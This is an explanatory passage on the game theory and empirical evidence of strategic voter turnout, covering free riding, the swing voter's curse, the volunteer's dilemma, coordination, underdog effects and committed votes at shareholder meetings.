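
Real voters are rarely fully informed or completely ignorant. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) models voters whose expertise ranges from no better than a coin toss to always right. They all want the better candidate to win. Those above some threshold of expertise vote for the candidate they think is better, and those below it abstain.

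In a large electorate, citizens vote only if their expertise, or chance of being right, is above a threshold *T*. This threshold is the level at which the average expertise of those who vote equals *T*² / (*T*² + (1 − *T*)²). If every level of expertise from 50 to 100 percent is equally common, *T* is about 71 percent, and 59 percent of citizens vote. Someone with a 70 percent chance of being right stays home, although her vote would be useful if she were the only voter. Those who vote follow their own opinions, so they don't form a bloc for either candidate.

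The threshold for voting depends on everyone else's expertise, so the same person might vote in a poorly informed electorate and abstain in a well-informed one. *Empirical Evidence of Strategic Voter Abstention* (McMurray, 2010) looks for this pattern in the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys. McMurray ranked respondents against others in the same state and year, then tested whether rank predicted voting when actual education, age and income were held fixed.

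The clearest results come from people who had already voted for president and could also vote for governor or senator on the same ballot. Moving from the bottom to the top of the state's education ranking made a person about 22 percentage points more likely to vote in the second race. The amount of education made no detectable difference once rank was included. Since these people were already in the voting booth, the time and effort of getting there can't explain why some of them left part of the ballot blank. Many people who hadn't voted told the interviewers that they had, but McMurray found similar patterns for overall turnout in the years when survey staff checked public records.

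A newer study, *Do Voters Trust Other Voters?* (McMurray, 2025), looks at peers directly, across 19 presidential elections from 1948 to 2020. Interviewers rated each respondent's political knowledge on a five-point scale. A person one step higher on the scale was about 15 percentage points more likely to vote. But if a tenth of her peers moved from the low end of the scale to the high end, she became 2.5 to 3.4 points less likely to vote. The same change made people who had voted for president about 1.6 points less likely to vote for Congress as well. The pattern also appeared in primaries, and when education or age was used in place of political knowledge, but not when income was.

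These are correlations, and turnout could be affecting peers' measured knowledge rather than the reverse. McMurray measures peers' knowledge among people who voted, and a high turnout may bring in more people who know little. He reports similar results when he includes nonvoters, which weakens this objection. He also controls for lasting differences between states and for national changes from year to year, but other changes within a state could still affect both knowledge and turnout. He suggests following people who move from one state to another.

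The other half of the result fits poorly with the free-rider effect. When the share of poorly informed peers rose by ten percentage points, a person became 0.7 to 1.6 points more likely to vote. If informed people commonly left the voting to the uninformed, we might expect a decrease instead. But this isn't a direct test, because the estimate covers all citizens, not only informed supporters of a favoured candidate. Poorly informed peers may also split evenly between A and B, in which case a supporter of A can't rely on them to supply the winning votes.

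### Where certain votes come from

The club member's plan works only if her uninformed colleagues come to the meeting and vote for A. Many of the things that bring people to a meeting give them no reason to favor one candidate over another.

A voter who turns out from duty or habit can still leave blank any question she doesn't understand. In Illinois in 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor, but only 2,144,200 voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution, so nearly a million people who voted for governor skipped the amendment. Feddersen and Pesendorfer point out that fatigue can't explain the gap, because constitutional proposals come first on Illinois ballots.

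Compulsory voting has a similar limit. It can make uninformed people turn out, but if 100 of them choose at random, A's expected lead is zero, and one candidate will typically finish about ten votes ahead. If each has a 60 percent chance of choosing A, the expected lead is 20 votes, and A comes out ahead about 97 percent of the time. Compulsory voting therefore reliably helps A only if the uninformed voters share a leaning toward A. The number of uninformed votes also depends on the ballot. In *The Case for Nil Votes*, Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro ran a laboratory experiment in which some ballots offered an explicit option to vote for nobody. This option reduced the number of uninformed votes under both compulsory and voluntary voting, so a supporter who relies on compelled voters needs to know whether they have it.

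Uninformed voters can favor one candidate because of a first impression. The uninformed voter in the opening example will reliably vote for the status quo if she acts on her 90 percent belief without considering when her vote would matter. Such leanings can be hard to change. *The Dark Side of the Vote*, MS2Discovery's summary of a talk by the political scientist Rebecca Morton, describes an experiment in which some voters were biased. In theory, learning which policies had succeeded elsewhere should have corrected the bias, but it didn't.

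A party label or a familiar name can also guide people who know nothing else about the candidates. It takes little effort to use and usually stays the same throughout a campaign. But people who vote by the label are like the five voters who follow one newspaper, because A could lose all their votes at once if a scandal ruined the party's name. A label may also carry information about what a candidate will do, so people who rely on it aren't necessarily making the mistake that Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe.

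A strong preference for the candidate is the most secure source of these votes, because it explains both why the voters back the candidate and why they are uninformed. *Abstention, ideology and information acquisition* (Oliveros 2012) models voters who can pay to learn more about which candidate is right for the circumstances, and who differ in how much they would suffer from each kind of mistake. Suppose a voter would lose 20 if B were wrongly elected but only 1 if A were. Setting aside what she might infer from a close vote, she should back A unless she is more than 95 percent sure that B is right. Modest research is very unlikely to make her that sure, so she doesn't do any. Oliveros calls such voters "strong supporters".

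If the five club members are like this, the sixth can safely rely on them. The five have no reason to defer to better-informed colleagues whose research would hardly ever change their minds. They still need a reason to turn up, though, because Oliveros assumes voting is free.

Finally, a vote is certain if it has already been cast and everyone can see it. In *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies*, Yaish, Abramova and Böhme (2024) study elections with a running public count, such as online scheduling polls. Their simplest election has one supporter of each candidate, one uninformed voter and two rounds. The uninformed voter joins whoever is ahead, or tosses a coin if nobody is. Suppose A's supporter waits in the first round and then sees a single vote for A. She didn't cast it, and B's supporter never would, so it must have come from the uninformed voter. She may now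 be able to win without the cost of voting. Yaish and colleagues call this the "free rider" effect.

Even here, A's supporter can count on one vote for A but not on a win, because B's supporter may still vote and force a tie. She should stay home only if the cost of voting, as a fraction of the value of a pivotal vote, exceeds the probability that B's supporter will vote. In the equilibria where both supporters wait for the second round, each votes with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between voting and staying home. If voting costs 0.8 of what a pivotal vote is worth, A's supporter stays home 80 percent of the time, and B's supporter votes 80 percent of the time.

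Some evidence from real elections supports the assumption that uninformed voters follow the leader. Yaish and colleagues cite research on French presidential elections from 1981 to 2012, in which people who could see exit polls before voting were more likely to back the expected winner. Another study they cite found that early official tallies had a similar effect in Brazil in 2018. But such voters are of limited help to a free rider, because they back A only once A is ahead. When the uninformed voter never votes in the first round, the model's informed voters have good reason to vote early and create the lead themselves, unless somebody else might create it for them.

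### Why both groups can't rely on each other

The free-rider effect and the swing voter's curse rest on conflicting expectations. A's informed supporters stay home because they expect the uninformed to vote for A, while the uninformed stay home because they expect the informed to vote. If both groups stay home, both expectations are false and a coin toss decides the election. An informed supporter who foresaw this could win the election for A by voting, so she would vote if the cost were less than half of *v*.

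Informed and uninformed voters cannot both be right to stay home and count on the other group to vote. If the informed vote and the uninformed leave the decision to them, the outcome is the one Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe, and nobody is free-riding on uninformed votes. There may also be outcomes in which both groups vote some of the time, but then neither group's votes are certain.

The informed will stay home only if the uninformed have a reason to vote even though they know others are better informed. The uninformed may strongly prefer A, or they may habitually vote on first impressions without thinking about the other voters. They may also vote because their aims differ from those of the informed. The club member is a partisan who would vote for A whatever the facts were, so the other five would learn nothing from her vote about which proposal suits them and have no reason to leave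 the decision to her. The circle also breaks if the uninformed vote first and everyone can see the count.

The informed voters may instead be independents. Suppose three uninformed voters always vote for A, who is the better candidate with probability 0.9. Four independents know which candidate is better and want that candidate to win. Each independent values a win by the better candidate at 10 and has a voting cost of 1.

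If the facts favour A, the four stay home and A wins by three votes to none. If the facts favour B, all four vote and B wins by four votes to three. Each of the four has a reason to vote, because a missing vote would produce a tie and lower her expected payoff by 5. She must also trust the other three to vote, since one or two votes for B would not change the result. The better candidate always wins, and the informed voters vote only one time in ten.

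An observer learns more from turnout than from the margin of victory. When A is better, the four voters who know the facts see no need to object, so turnout is three and A wins three to nil, which looks like an uninformed decision. When B is better, all four vote for B, so turnout is seven and B wins four to three, which looks like a divided electorate even though everyone who knew the facts agreed.

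In the example, the arrival of informed voters is evidence against A, but turnout doesn't always work this way. Oliveros describes "weak supporters", who lean towards a candidate, gather some information, and vote only if it confirms their leaning. Turnout by A's weak supporters is therefore evidence for A.

This arrangement is vulnerable to absences among the informed voters. Suppose that when B is better, each of the four informed voters has a one-in-ten chance of missing the vote, independently of the others. A then wins about 20 percent of the time when B is better, because a single absence produces a tie. An uninformed voter's vote for A can change the result only when B is better and an informed voter is missing, which is the swing voter's curse again. If one of the three uninformed voters stayed home, the error rate would fall to about 3 percent, and A would still win by two votes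 to none whenever A was better.

If a second uninformed voter stayed home, the error would fall to about 0.2 percent. But if the third stayed home too, A would get no votes, and the election would end in a coin toss exactly when A is the better candidate, which is nine times out of ten. Three uninformed voters who thought this through would want exactly one of them to vote, and if voting cost them anything, each would prefer that one of the others did it.

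## What happens when every supporter reasons the same way?

A's informed supporters can end up like the three uninformed voters in the last example, each hoping that somebody else will vote. Until now, only the club member has been deciding whether to vote. But every other discretionary supporter of A can decide to stay home for the same reason she can, so she can no longer treat their votes as given.

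Suppose the opponents' votes are fixed and only A's discretionary supporters choose whether to vote. If A's committed voters already outnumber the opponents who will vote, the discretionary supporters can all stay home and A still wins. Their identical reasoning does no harm because none of them was relying on the others. But if the committed votes only produce a tie, A needs one more vote, and it has to come from a discretionary supporter, who would rather not cast it.

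### One missing vote

Suppose all four opponents in the ten-member club will come, but A has only four committed voters and two discretionary supporters. As before, a win is worth 10 to each supporter and voting costs 1. If neither of the two comes, a coin toss decides and each can expect 5. If only one comes, A wins, and the one who came gets 9 while the other gets 10. If both come, each gets 9. So each would come if she knew the other was staying home, and stay home if she knew the other was coming.

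This is a volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one person's costly act benefits a whole group and each member prefers that another perform it. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, pointed out that each player's best choice depends on what the others do. He connected the dilemma with "diffusion of responsibility", the idea, described by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané in 1968, that bystanders to an emergency may each leave it to the others to help.

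Suppose that *n* supporters cannot talk to each other and nothing marks one of them out as the person who should go. It is then natural to look for a type-symmetric equilibrium, in which they all vote with the same probability *p* and none of them could do better by changing her own choice. They can't all be certain to vote, because each would then stay home. Nor can they all be certain to stay home, because each would then go. So each must be indifferent between the two. Her vote gains her *v*/2 if none of the other *n* − 1 supporters votes, and nothing otherwise, so

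(*v*/2) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *c*, which gives *p* = 1 − (2*c*/*v*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

Palfrey and Rosenthal derived this formula for an election in which only one side has supporters. The table shows the formula applied to the tied club.

| Discretionary supporters | Chance that each votes | Average number of votes | Chance that nobody votes | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 4.0% | 98.0% |
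| 3 | 0.55 | 1.66 | 8.9% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.66 | 13.4% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.64 | 16.7% | 91.6% |
| 100 | 0.016 | 1.61 | 19.7% | 90.2% |

A group of a hundred supporters is less likely than a pair to produce at least one vote. For a supporter to be indifferent between voting and staying home, the chance that all the others stay home must be exactly 20 percent, whatever the group's size. As the group grows, each supporter becomes less likely to vote, by just enough to keep that chance the same. Nobody votes if she stays home too. In a pair, she does so only 20 percent of the time, so the chance that nobody votes is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. In a group of a hundred, she almost always stays home, so the chance is nearly 20 percent.

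The average number of votes hardly changes either. As the group grows, it approaches the natural logarithm of *v*/2*c*, which is 1.61 here. Palfrey and Rosenthal noted that this limit rises slowly as the cost of voting falls. Even if voting cost a millionth of what a win is worth, a very large unopposed group would cast only about 13 votes on average.

Free riding gains these supporters nothing on average. A supporter who votes gets 9 for certain, and since she is indifferent between voting and staying home, she expects 9 from staying home too. Staying home saves her an evening, but the added risk of losing the election exactly offsets that gain.

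All of this assumes that every supporter has the same cost. Suppose instead that each supporter's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and that only she knows it. She no longer needs to decide at random. She votes if her cost is below some threshold, and her choice is unpredictable to the others only because they don't know her cost. With five supporters, the threshold is 0.75, and nobody votes 9.4 percent of the time. With a hundred, the threshold falls to 0.08, but usually at least one supporter's cost is even lower, so nobody votes only 1.6 percent of the time. A larger group can therefore do better if it includes people whose cost of voting is close to zero.

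Starting with fewer committed votes can even raise A's chance of winning. If A loses one committed voter in the tied club, it starts one vote behind. The two discretionary supporters now both vote, because the first vote makes a tie and the second breaks it, and each is worth 5. A is then certain to win, compared with a 98 percent chance when it started level. With five discretionary supporters, the same loss raises each one's chance of voting from 33 to 58 percent and A's chance of winning from 93.3 to 94.3 percent.

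### When one person knows it is her job

The volunteer's dilemma also has one equilibrium for each supporter in which that person votes and the rest stay home. If everybody expects Ann to vote, she prefers voting (9) to leaving the result to a coin toss (5), and nobody else has a reason to join her. Candidate A always wins. Ann does as well as she would in the equilibrium where every supporter randomizes between voting and staying home, and everyone else does better.

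Palfrey and Rosenthal concluded that treating everyone alike was not a good enough reason to favour the symmetric outcome. But an asymmetric outcome requires the supporters to know which of them is Ann. In later work with Kirill Pogorelskiy, Palfrey set asymmetric equilibria aside as implausible unless something distinguishes the players. Each view seems right for a different kind of group. Five friends with a chairwoman can easily settle on her, while five hundred strangers who prefer the same candidate have no obvious way to choose.

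### Two teams at once

In Palfrey and Rosenthal's full model, supporters on both sides decide simultaneously whether to vote. Everyone knows how many supporters each side has, all have the same benefit from winning and the same cost of voting, and nobody votes out of duty.

If the teams are equal in size and voting costs less than half of *v*, there is an equilibrium in which everybody votes. The result is a tie, and anyone who stayed home would make their side lose. If the teams are unequal, an equilibrium requires at least one team to leave some choices to chance. If everybody made a definite choice, somebody would always gain by changing it. If one side led by two or more, no single vote would matter, so each voter would rather have stayed home. If the sides were tied, somebody still at home could win the election by voting. If one side led by a single vote, a supporter of the other side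 who was still at home could force a tie by voting. If that side had no one left at home, each of its voters would do better to stay home, since it would lose either way.

Many equilibria remain. With three supporters on each side and a voting cost of about a quarter of *v*, Palfrey and Rosenthal found eleven, and they were reluctant to make predictions for small electorates. In large electorates, they found only two kinds.

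In the first kind, turnout is high. Suppose that 70 people support A, 50 support B, and a coin toss settles ties. Fifty particular supporters of A vote for certain and the other 20 stay home. A supporter of B can affect the result only by creating a 50–50 tie, which requires all 49 of her teammates to vote. The chance of that must be 20 percent, so each supporter of B votes with probability 0.2^(1/49), or about 0.968. In the volunteer's dilemma, the same kind of expression gave the chance of staying home, because a vote there mattered only if nobody else voted.

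About 98 of the 120 people vote, and A wins 90 percent of the time. As the electorate grows, turnout in this kind of equilibrium approaches twice the smaller side's share of the population. Turnout also rises with the cost of voting. If voting cost 2 instead of 1, B's supporters would need a 40 percent chance of completing the tie to make voting worthwhile, so each would vote with probability 0.981. The result describes the conditions that make people indifferent between voting and staying home. It doesn't explain how they would get from one equilibrium to the other, so it would be odd to conclude that election officials could raise turnout by making voting harder.

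In the second kind, almost nobody votes. Suppose B is the status quo and wins ties, one supporter of B is certain to vote, and A has thousands of supporters. A then needs two votes to win. Each of A's supporters will vote only if there is at least a one-in-ten chance that exactly one teammate votes, because in that case her vote decides the election and is worth the full 10. In equilibrium, A's supporters together cast 0.11 votes on average, and B wins more than 99 percent of the time. Even at the highest cost for which this equilibrium exists in a large group, about 37 percent of *v*, A's supporters cast one vote on average and B wins 74 percent of the time.

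That outcome is as much a failure of coordination as of effort, because a single vote for A achieves nothing by itself. It also depends on the tie rule. If a coin toss settled ties, one supporter of A could force a toss worth 5 to her at a cost of 1, so she would vote and the outcome would not be stable. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that the tie rule matters a great deal when either team is small, but little when both are large.

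The tie rule can also remove the volunteer's dilemma. If A were the status quo in the tied club, A would win the tie and neither discretionary supporter would need to come. If ties went to B, the missing vote would be worth 10 instead of 5, and each of the two would come 90 percent of the time. Both would stay home 1 percent of the time, so A would win 99 percent of the time, slightly more often than under a coin toss.

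The example with 70 and 50 supporters shows why majorities have more reason to free-ride. B can never cast more than 50 votes, so A can match that with 20 of its supporters staying home, while B has no supporters to spare. A's 20 abstainers expect a payoff of 9.0, compared with 8.0 for the 50 A supporters who vote.

Palfrey and Rosenthal did not regard free riding as bad in general. Votes on opposite sides cancel out, so when two equal teams turn out in full, a coin toss decides the winner, just as it would if everyone had stayed home. Competition between the teams causes this wasted effort, and abstention reduces it. Free riding does harm when it lets the smaller side win.

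### What later work proved

Some of these conclusions about large electorates began as conjectures. Nöldeke and Peña (2015), in *The symmetric equilibria of symmetric voter participation games with complete information*, settled the case of two equal teams in which every supporter on both sides votes with the same probability. Full turnout is always an equilibrium in this case. They proved that two others exist if the cost of voting is above a critical level, one if it is exactly at that level, and none if it is below. The critical level falls as the teams grow. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, the two extra equilibria exist when each side has at least 32 supporters.

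Two equilibria exist because a vote is most likely to matter when almost nobody votes or almost everybody does, since the two sides' totals then have little room to differ. With 100 supporters on each side, each person votes with a probability of about 9 percent in one equilibrium and 91 percent in the other. With 1,000 on each side, the probabilities are about 0.8 and 99.2 percent. In the low-turnout equilibrium, each side casts about eight votes however large the electorate becomes. Nöldeke and Peña proved that as the sides grow, the lower probability always falls towards zero and the higher one always rises towards 100 percent. A higher cost of voting also widens the gap between the two probabilities.

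These results extend to unequal teams if the larger team's surplus members abstain. With 150 supporters of A and 100 of B, 50 of A's supporters can abstain while everyone else behaves as if the teams were equal. As before, only the majority has free riders who are certain to stay home, and someone has to decide who they are.

The high-turnout equilibria depend on voters knowing a great deal about how others will vote. In the example with 70 and 50 supporters, a vote for B is worthwhile only because exactly 50 people are sure to vote for A. If A's total might be anywhere from 40 to 60, an exact tie would be much less likely and many of B's supporters would stay home. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1985), in *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty*, studied elections in which people are unsure of one another's preferences and costs. They found that in a large electorate with this uncertainty,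 people vote only if their net cost is negligible or negative, for example because their sense of duty outweighs the trouble of voting.

This change removes most of the turnout that the 1983 model seemed to explain. It also means most people who stay home are not free riding on their fellow supporters, since a single vote hardly ever changes the result for either side. The winner is then likely to be the side with more supporters who vote whatever the odds.

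### When supporters agree only in part

So far all of A's supporters have wanted the same thing, but an opposition often consists of several groups that dislike the government and prefer different parties. Aköz and Zakharov (2020), in *Polarized Electorate and Turnout*, found that when each group has its own party to vote for, fewer opposition supporters vote as the groups' preferences grow more alike.

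Suppose two opposition groups are the same size. Each values a victory by its own party at 1, a victory by the other opposition party at *a*, and a victory by the government at 0. Under proportional representation, where parties share power in proportion to their votes, a vote for one opposition party takes a little power from the government and a little from the other opposition party. Taking power from the other opposition party is worth less as *a* rises. If a voter sees the two parties as interchangeable (*a* = 1), it is worth nothing to her, and the other party's votes against the government are as good as votes for her own party.

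In Aköz and Zakharov's model, a government supported by half the electorate gets about 44 percent of the votes when the opposition groups care nothing for each other's parties, and 50 percent when they see the two parties as interchangeable. Aköz and Zakharov call this a free-rider effect, but that is only part of the explanation. Turnout also falls because less is at stake between the opposition parties.

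The same result can also occur in elections where the party with the most votes takes everything, but only under much narrower conditions. In a large electorate, an equilibrium in which both opposition groups support their own parties exists only if the sizes of the groups and the strength of their preferences satisfy an exact equation. Otherwise, voters concentrate on two parties.

If the opposition has only one party, closer agreement means that more people are enthusiastic about it. Under proportional representation, this raises opposition turnout. Under winner-take-all rules, turnout rises if the opposition is smaller than the government's camp, after weighting its members by their enthusiasm, and falls if it is larger. This fall in turnout is the closest case to the free-rider effect in a two-candidate race, because new enthusiasm in one group makes the lead safer and other supporters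 respond by staying home.

### Agreeing on who votes

A group that can talk can easily solve the volunteer's dilemma. Five supporters could take turns, each voting at one meeting in five. A would win every time, and each supporter would average 9.8 per meeting instead of 9. They would need no promises or punishments, because the person whose turn it is wants to go once she knows that the others won't. They could do equally well by having a chairwoman name somebody or by drawing a name from a hat.

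The arrangement works less well if the chosen person might not appear. If she misses one meeting in ten, A wins 95 percent of the time, which is still better than the 93.3 percent when all five leave their attendance to chance. But nobody will volunteer as a reserve, because a second vote costs 1 and would be worth only 0.5 on average. A reserve would be worthwhile to the others only if the first person missed more than one meeting in five.

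Coordination is harder with two large teams, because a person who knows that her vote won't matter has no reason to cast it. Pogorelskiy (2014), in *Correlated Equilibria in Voter Turnout Games*, showed how communication can get around this. In his model, a mediator randomly chooses who should vote and privately tells each person whether to vote. Everyone knows how the mediator chooses. The plan is stable if each person does best by following her message. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, anyone told to vote must have at least a 20 percent chance of being pivotal, and anyone told to stay home must have at most a 20 percent chance.

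One of Pogorelskiy's plans works as follows for 70 supporters of A and 50 of B.

| How often | Supporters of A who vote | Supporters of B who vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50, chosen at random | All 50 | Tie |
| 57% | All 70 | All 50 | A wins |
| 23% | None | All 50 | B wins |

A supporter of B always votes, and she is pivotal in the 20 percent of elections that end in a tie. A supporter of A who receives a request to vote can't tell whether 49 or 69 teammates have also received one, and her chance of being pivotal is exactly 20 percent, the same as if she receives no request. So everyone is willing to follow this plan, and turnout averages 100 out of 120.

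The plan depends on secrecy. If A's supporters learned that all 70 of them had been asked to vote, each would see that her vote was unnecessary and stay home. A's supporters also wouldn't choose this plan themselves, because it gives A a 67 percent chance of winning, whereas A wins 90 percent of the time if 50 named supporters are certain to vote and everybody knows it. Pogorelskiy was looking for the highest turnout that communication could sustain, and he found that it is always at least twice the size of the minority. But the lowest averages less than two votes, and every level in between has a plan that produces it, so communication doesn't make high turnout likely in this model.

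Party leaders are the obvious mediators. Pogorelskiy observes that earlier theories of group voting usually assume a few leaders can use money or social pressure to get their followers to vote, without explaining why the followers obey. One such theory explains this by civic duty, but civic duty would get people to the polls without a leader. The problem doesn't arise in a small group, because a leader who picks one person has already given her a reason to vote.

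In *Communication Among Voters Benefits the Majority Party*, Palfrey and Pogorelskiy (2017) tested what happens when people can talk without a mediator. In their laboratory elections, members of two teams of known but unequal size each chose whether to vote at a cost or abstain. Depending on the session, players could send computer messages to everyone, only to their own team, or to no one. The experimenters also varied the cost of voting and the size of the minority.

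Messages within teams raised turnout, while messages to everyone lowered it when voting was cheap and made no significant difference when voting was expensive. In almost all the sessions with communication, players' decisions were too closely related to have been made independently, as the 1983 model assumes they are. When players could talk only to their own team, their behaviour was consistent with the kind of coordinated plan Pogorelskiy describes if voting was cheap, but not if it was expensive.

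Talking increased the majority's lead in votes and its chance of winning under both forms of communication and at every voting cost and team size. This surprised Palfrey and Pogorelskiy, who knew of no theory that had predicted it. One possible reason is that the majority had more need to coordinate. It had enough supporters to win, and its main difficulty was making sure that they didn't all leave the voting to one another.

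## How do the opponents respond, and can the less popular side win?

When A's supporters stay home and rely on others to vote, B needs fewer votes to win, so B's supporters may decide that the trip is worthwhile after all. The club member didn't have to worry about this because her four opponents could not outvote five committed voters, but most leads are less safe than that.

### A lead the opponents can equal

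In a smaller club, a win is still worth 10 and voting still costs 1. A has some committed voters and one discretionary supporter, and B has two discretionary supporters. The three discretionary supporters decide at the same time whether to come.

If A has three committed votes, the two opponents cannot force a tie. Neither has a reason to vote, so A's supporter has no reason to vote either, and A wins three votes to none.

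If A has two committed votes, the opponents can tie only if both vote. Let *p* be the probability that A's supporter votes and *q* the probability that each opponent does. A's supporter can change the result only if both opponents vote, so her expected gain from voting is 5*q*². An opponent can change it only if the other opponent votes and A's supporter doesn't, so her expected gain is 5*q*(1 − *p*). Comparing these gains with the voting cost of 1 gives three type-symmetric equilibria.

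| Who might vote | A's supporter votes | Each opponent votes | A's chance of winning | Average payoff to A's supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| Only the opponents | 0 | 0.20 | 98% | 9.8 |
| Both sides | 0.55 | 0.45 | 95.5% | 9 |

In the first equilibrium, nobody votes because an opponent would achieve nothing by voting alone. In the second, each opponent thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other will vote, which is just enough to make voting worth the cost. This equilibrium is fragile because if each thought the other even slightly more likely to vote, both would want to vote for certain, and A's supporter would then want to vote too. In the third, there is a 20 percent chance that both opponents vote, which is just enough to make A's supporter willing to vote.

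When the opponents can equal a candidate's lead but not overtake it, a supporter may therefore be right to free ride, but this depends on what the opponents expect of one another as well as how many of them there are. The opponents' average payoff is zero in all three equilibria, the same as if they all stayed home.

With only one committed vote for A, she can no longer safely stay home. If she did, both opponents would vote and win two to one, and she would have done better to vote and force a tie. This version of the game also has three type-symmetric equilibria, and she votes with probability at least 0.89 in each.

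### Why underdogs turn out more heavily

The underdog effect, the higher turnout of the less popular candidate's supporters, does not require committed voters. *The Effect of Handicaps on Turnout for Large Electorates* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2019) attributes it to the majority's greater incentive to free-ride, as do Palfrey and Rosenthal.

A three-person election shows the effect on a small scale. Each person prefers A with probability 0.6 and has a voting cost equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5. Each knows only her own preference and cost, and a win is worth 10. In equilibrium, a supporter of A votes if her cost is below about 2.75, and a supporter of B votes if hers is below about 3.10. So 55 percent of A's supporters vote, compared with 62 percent of B's. The gap arises because the other two people are more likely to favour A, so a supporter of B is more likely to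 have her side one vote behind without her vote.

A would win 65 percent of the time if everybody voted. The underdogs' extra effort lowers that to 57 percent, so A is still more likely to win. *A unified analysis of rational voting with private values and group-specific costs* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2010) proves that, in small electorates generally, members of the minority are more likely to vote but the majority is more likely to win.

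In very large electorates, however, only people with very low voting costs still vote. Taylor and Yildirim found that the result then depends entirely on the people with the lowest costs in each group, so B can be the favourite despite having fewer supporters. Kaplow and Kominers (2020) argue in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* that so many people vote for reasons unrelated to changing the result that their votes outweigh the effects of pivotality, including the underdog effect. If they are right, the models that follow apply best to meetings and elections in which committed voters leave the result open.

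### Cheap, expensive and in between

*No Midcost Democracy* examines how the cost of voting affects the majority's chances when some people always vote. In its model, most people prefer A, and the committed voters divide between A and B in the same proportions as everybody else. Discretionary voters all have the same cost of voting and the same benefit from their side winning. They know how popular each side is, but not exactly how large the electorate is.

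Suppose there are about 10,000 people, 60 percent of them prefer A, and one person in five is committed. Committed votes then put A ahead 1,200 to 800. Winning is worth 1,000 to each person. The model allows five kinds of type-symmetric equilibrium, and the table gives an example of each, using the authors' names for them.

| Equilibrium | Discretionary voters who turn out | Cost of voting | Expected votes for A | Expected votes for B |
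|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-queue | None | 10 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Partial absenteeism | Some of B's | 6 | 1,200 | 1,161 |
| Coin-toss | Some on each side | 6 | 2,210 | 2,210 |
| Partial saturation | All of B's, some of A's | 3 | 4,079 | 4,000 |
| All-swipe | Everyone | Practically 0 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

The majority's candidate, A, is likelier to lose in the coin-toss equilibrium than in any other. About 44 percent of B's discretionary supporters vote, compared with 21 percent of A's, and this difference cancels A's advantage, so each candidate wins half the time.

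In this electorate, the coin-toss equilibrium exists only when voting costs between about 4.50 and 8.10. When two sides expect equal totals, a near-tie becomes less likely as the totals grow, so for each cost of voting there is one total at which a vote is just worth casting. At a cost of 6, that total is 2,210 votes per side. At a cost of 10, it would be about 800, which is fewer than the 1,200 votes already committed to A. At a cost of 3, it would be about 8,800, which is more than B's 4,000 supporters could supply.

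So A is safe at high costs because too few of B's discretionary supporters will vote to overcome the committed lead, and at low costs because B has too few supporters. The range of costs at which A is in danger falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the electorate's size. With a million people, it would run from about 0.45 to 0.81. It would disappear if more than two thirds of the electorate were committed, because A's committed voters would then outnumber all of B's supporters.

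The majority can still win at intermediate costs. At a cost of 6, the no-queue and partial-absenteeism equilibria also exist, and A is ahead in both. The model does not determine which of the three equilibria will occur. The advice to avoid intermediate costs is therefore a precaution, and it does not imply that the less popular side wins half of all such elections.

A could also lose within the safe ranges. The model counts A as the winner whenever A's expected vote total is higher than B's, because chance variation is small relative to a large total, but that variation isn't always small relative to A's lead. If the number of voters varied as much as the voters in the model believe it does, B would win about one time in five in the partial-absenteeism and partial-saturation examples. At a cost of 1, B's chance under partial saturation would fall to about 4 percent.

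The same equilibria arise if two parties, rather than individuals, choose how many supporters turn out. Party organisation makes no difference in this model because each party bears the voting costs of all its supporters but values a win no more than a single supporter does. A party that counted the benefit to all its supporters would send many more people to the polls.

### Leads that keep both sides at home

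In their earlier paper, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada start from the lead itself, which they call a handicap. They show that a large enough lead leaves only one equilibrium, in which no discretionary voter on either side turns out. The lead required is roughly proportional to the square of *v*/*c* and does not grow with the electorate.

Suppose again that a win is worth 10, voting costs 1, and thousands of people have yet to decide. B's supporters need a one-in-five chance of being pivotal. If they are 17 votes behind, no level of turnout gives them that chance, because their total would have to land on one of two particular numbers, and it varies too much to do so that often. So they stay home, and A's supporters have nothing to respond to. The same would be true with millions of people. If voting cost half as much, the lead needed to keep B's supporters home would be about 65 votes,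 roughly four times as large.

Both sides stay home, A's supporters because they are free riding and B's because they have given up. Gersbach and colleagues find that smaller leads allow several equilibria with different results, as in the club where A had two committed votes. A visible lead of a few votes therefore doesn't reliably predict what the remaining voters will do.

A proposed procedure called Assessment Voting would make use of large leads. A randomly chosen group is required or paid to vote first, and officials publish its totals. Everyone else may then vote, and all ballots count equally. If the first group is large enough, it will almost certainly put the majority's choice so far ahead that nobody else bothers to vote. Swiss citizens voted on ten federal initiatives in 2018, and under the proposal each tenth of the population could have gone first on one of them. Every citizen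 would keep the right to vote on all ten, but most would have little reason to vote on the nine where they didn't go first. The procedure would need protection against attempts to influence who goes first.

### The committed lead at shareholder meetings

Researchers can study these forces in shareholder meetings because published records identify many of the committed voters. In *Freeriders and Underdogs*, Zachariadis, Cvijanovic and Groen-Xu (2025) classify as committed the investment funds that must vote and insiders such as directors and very large owners. They treat all other shareholders as discretionary voters.

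Let A be the option that most committed shares support. If committed holders own a fraction *γ* of all shares and a fraction *s* of their votes go to A, the committed lead, measured as a fraction of the discretionary shares, is

*L* = *γ*(2*s* − 1) / (1 − *γ*).

For example, if committed holders own 20 percent of the shares and cast 80 percent of their votes for A, *L* is 0.15. The discretionary holders who prefer B must outvote those who prefer A by 15 percent of all discretionary shares just to tie.

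Now let *t*ᴬ and *t*ᴮ be the turnout rates of the discretionary holders who prefer A and B. The vote is tied when the share of discretionary holders who prefer A equals

*p** = (*t*ᴮ − *L*) / (*t*ᴬ + *t*ᴮ),

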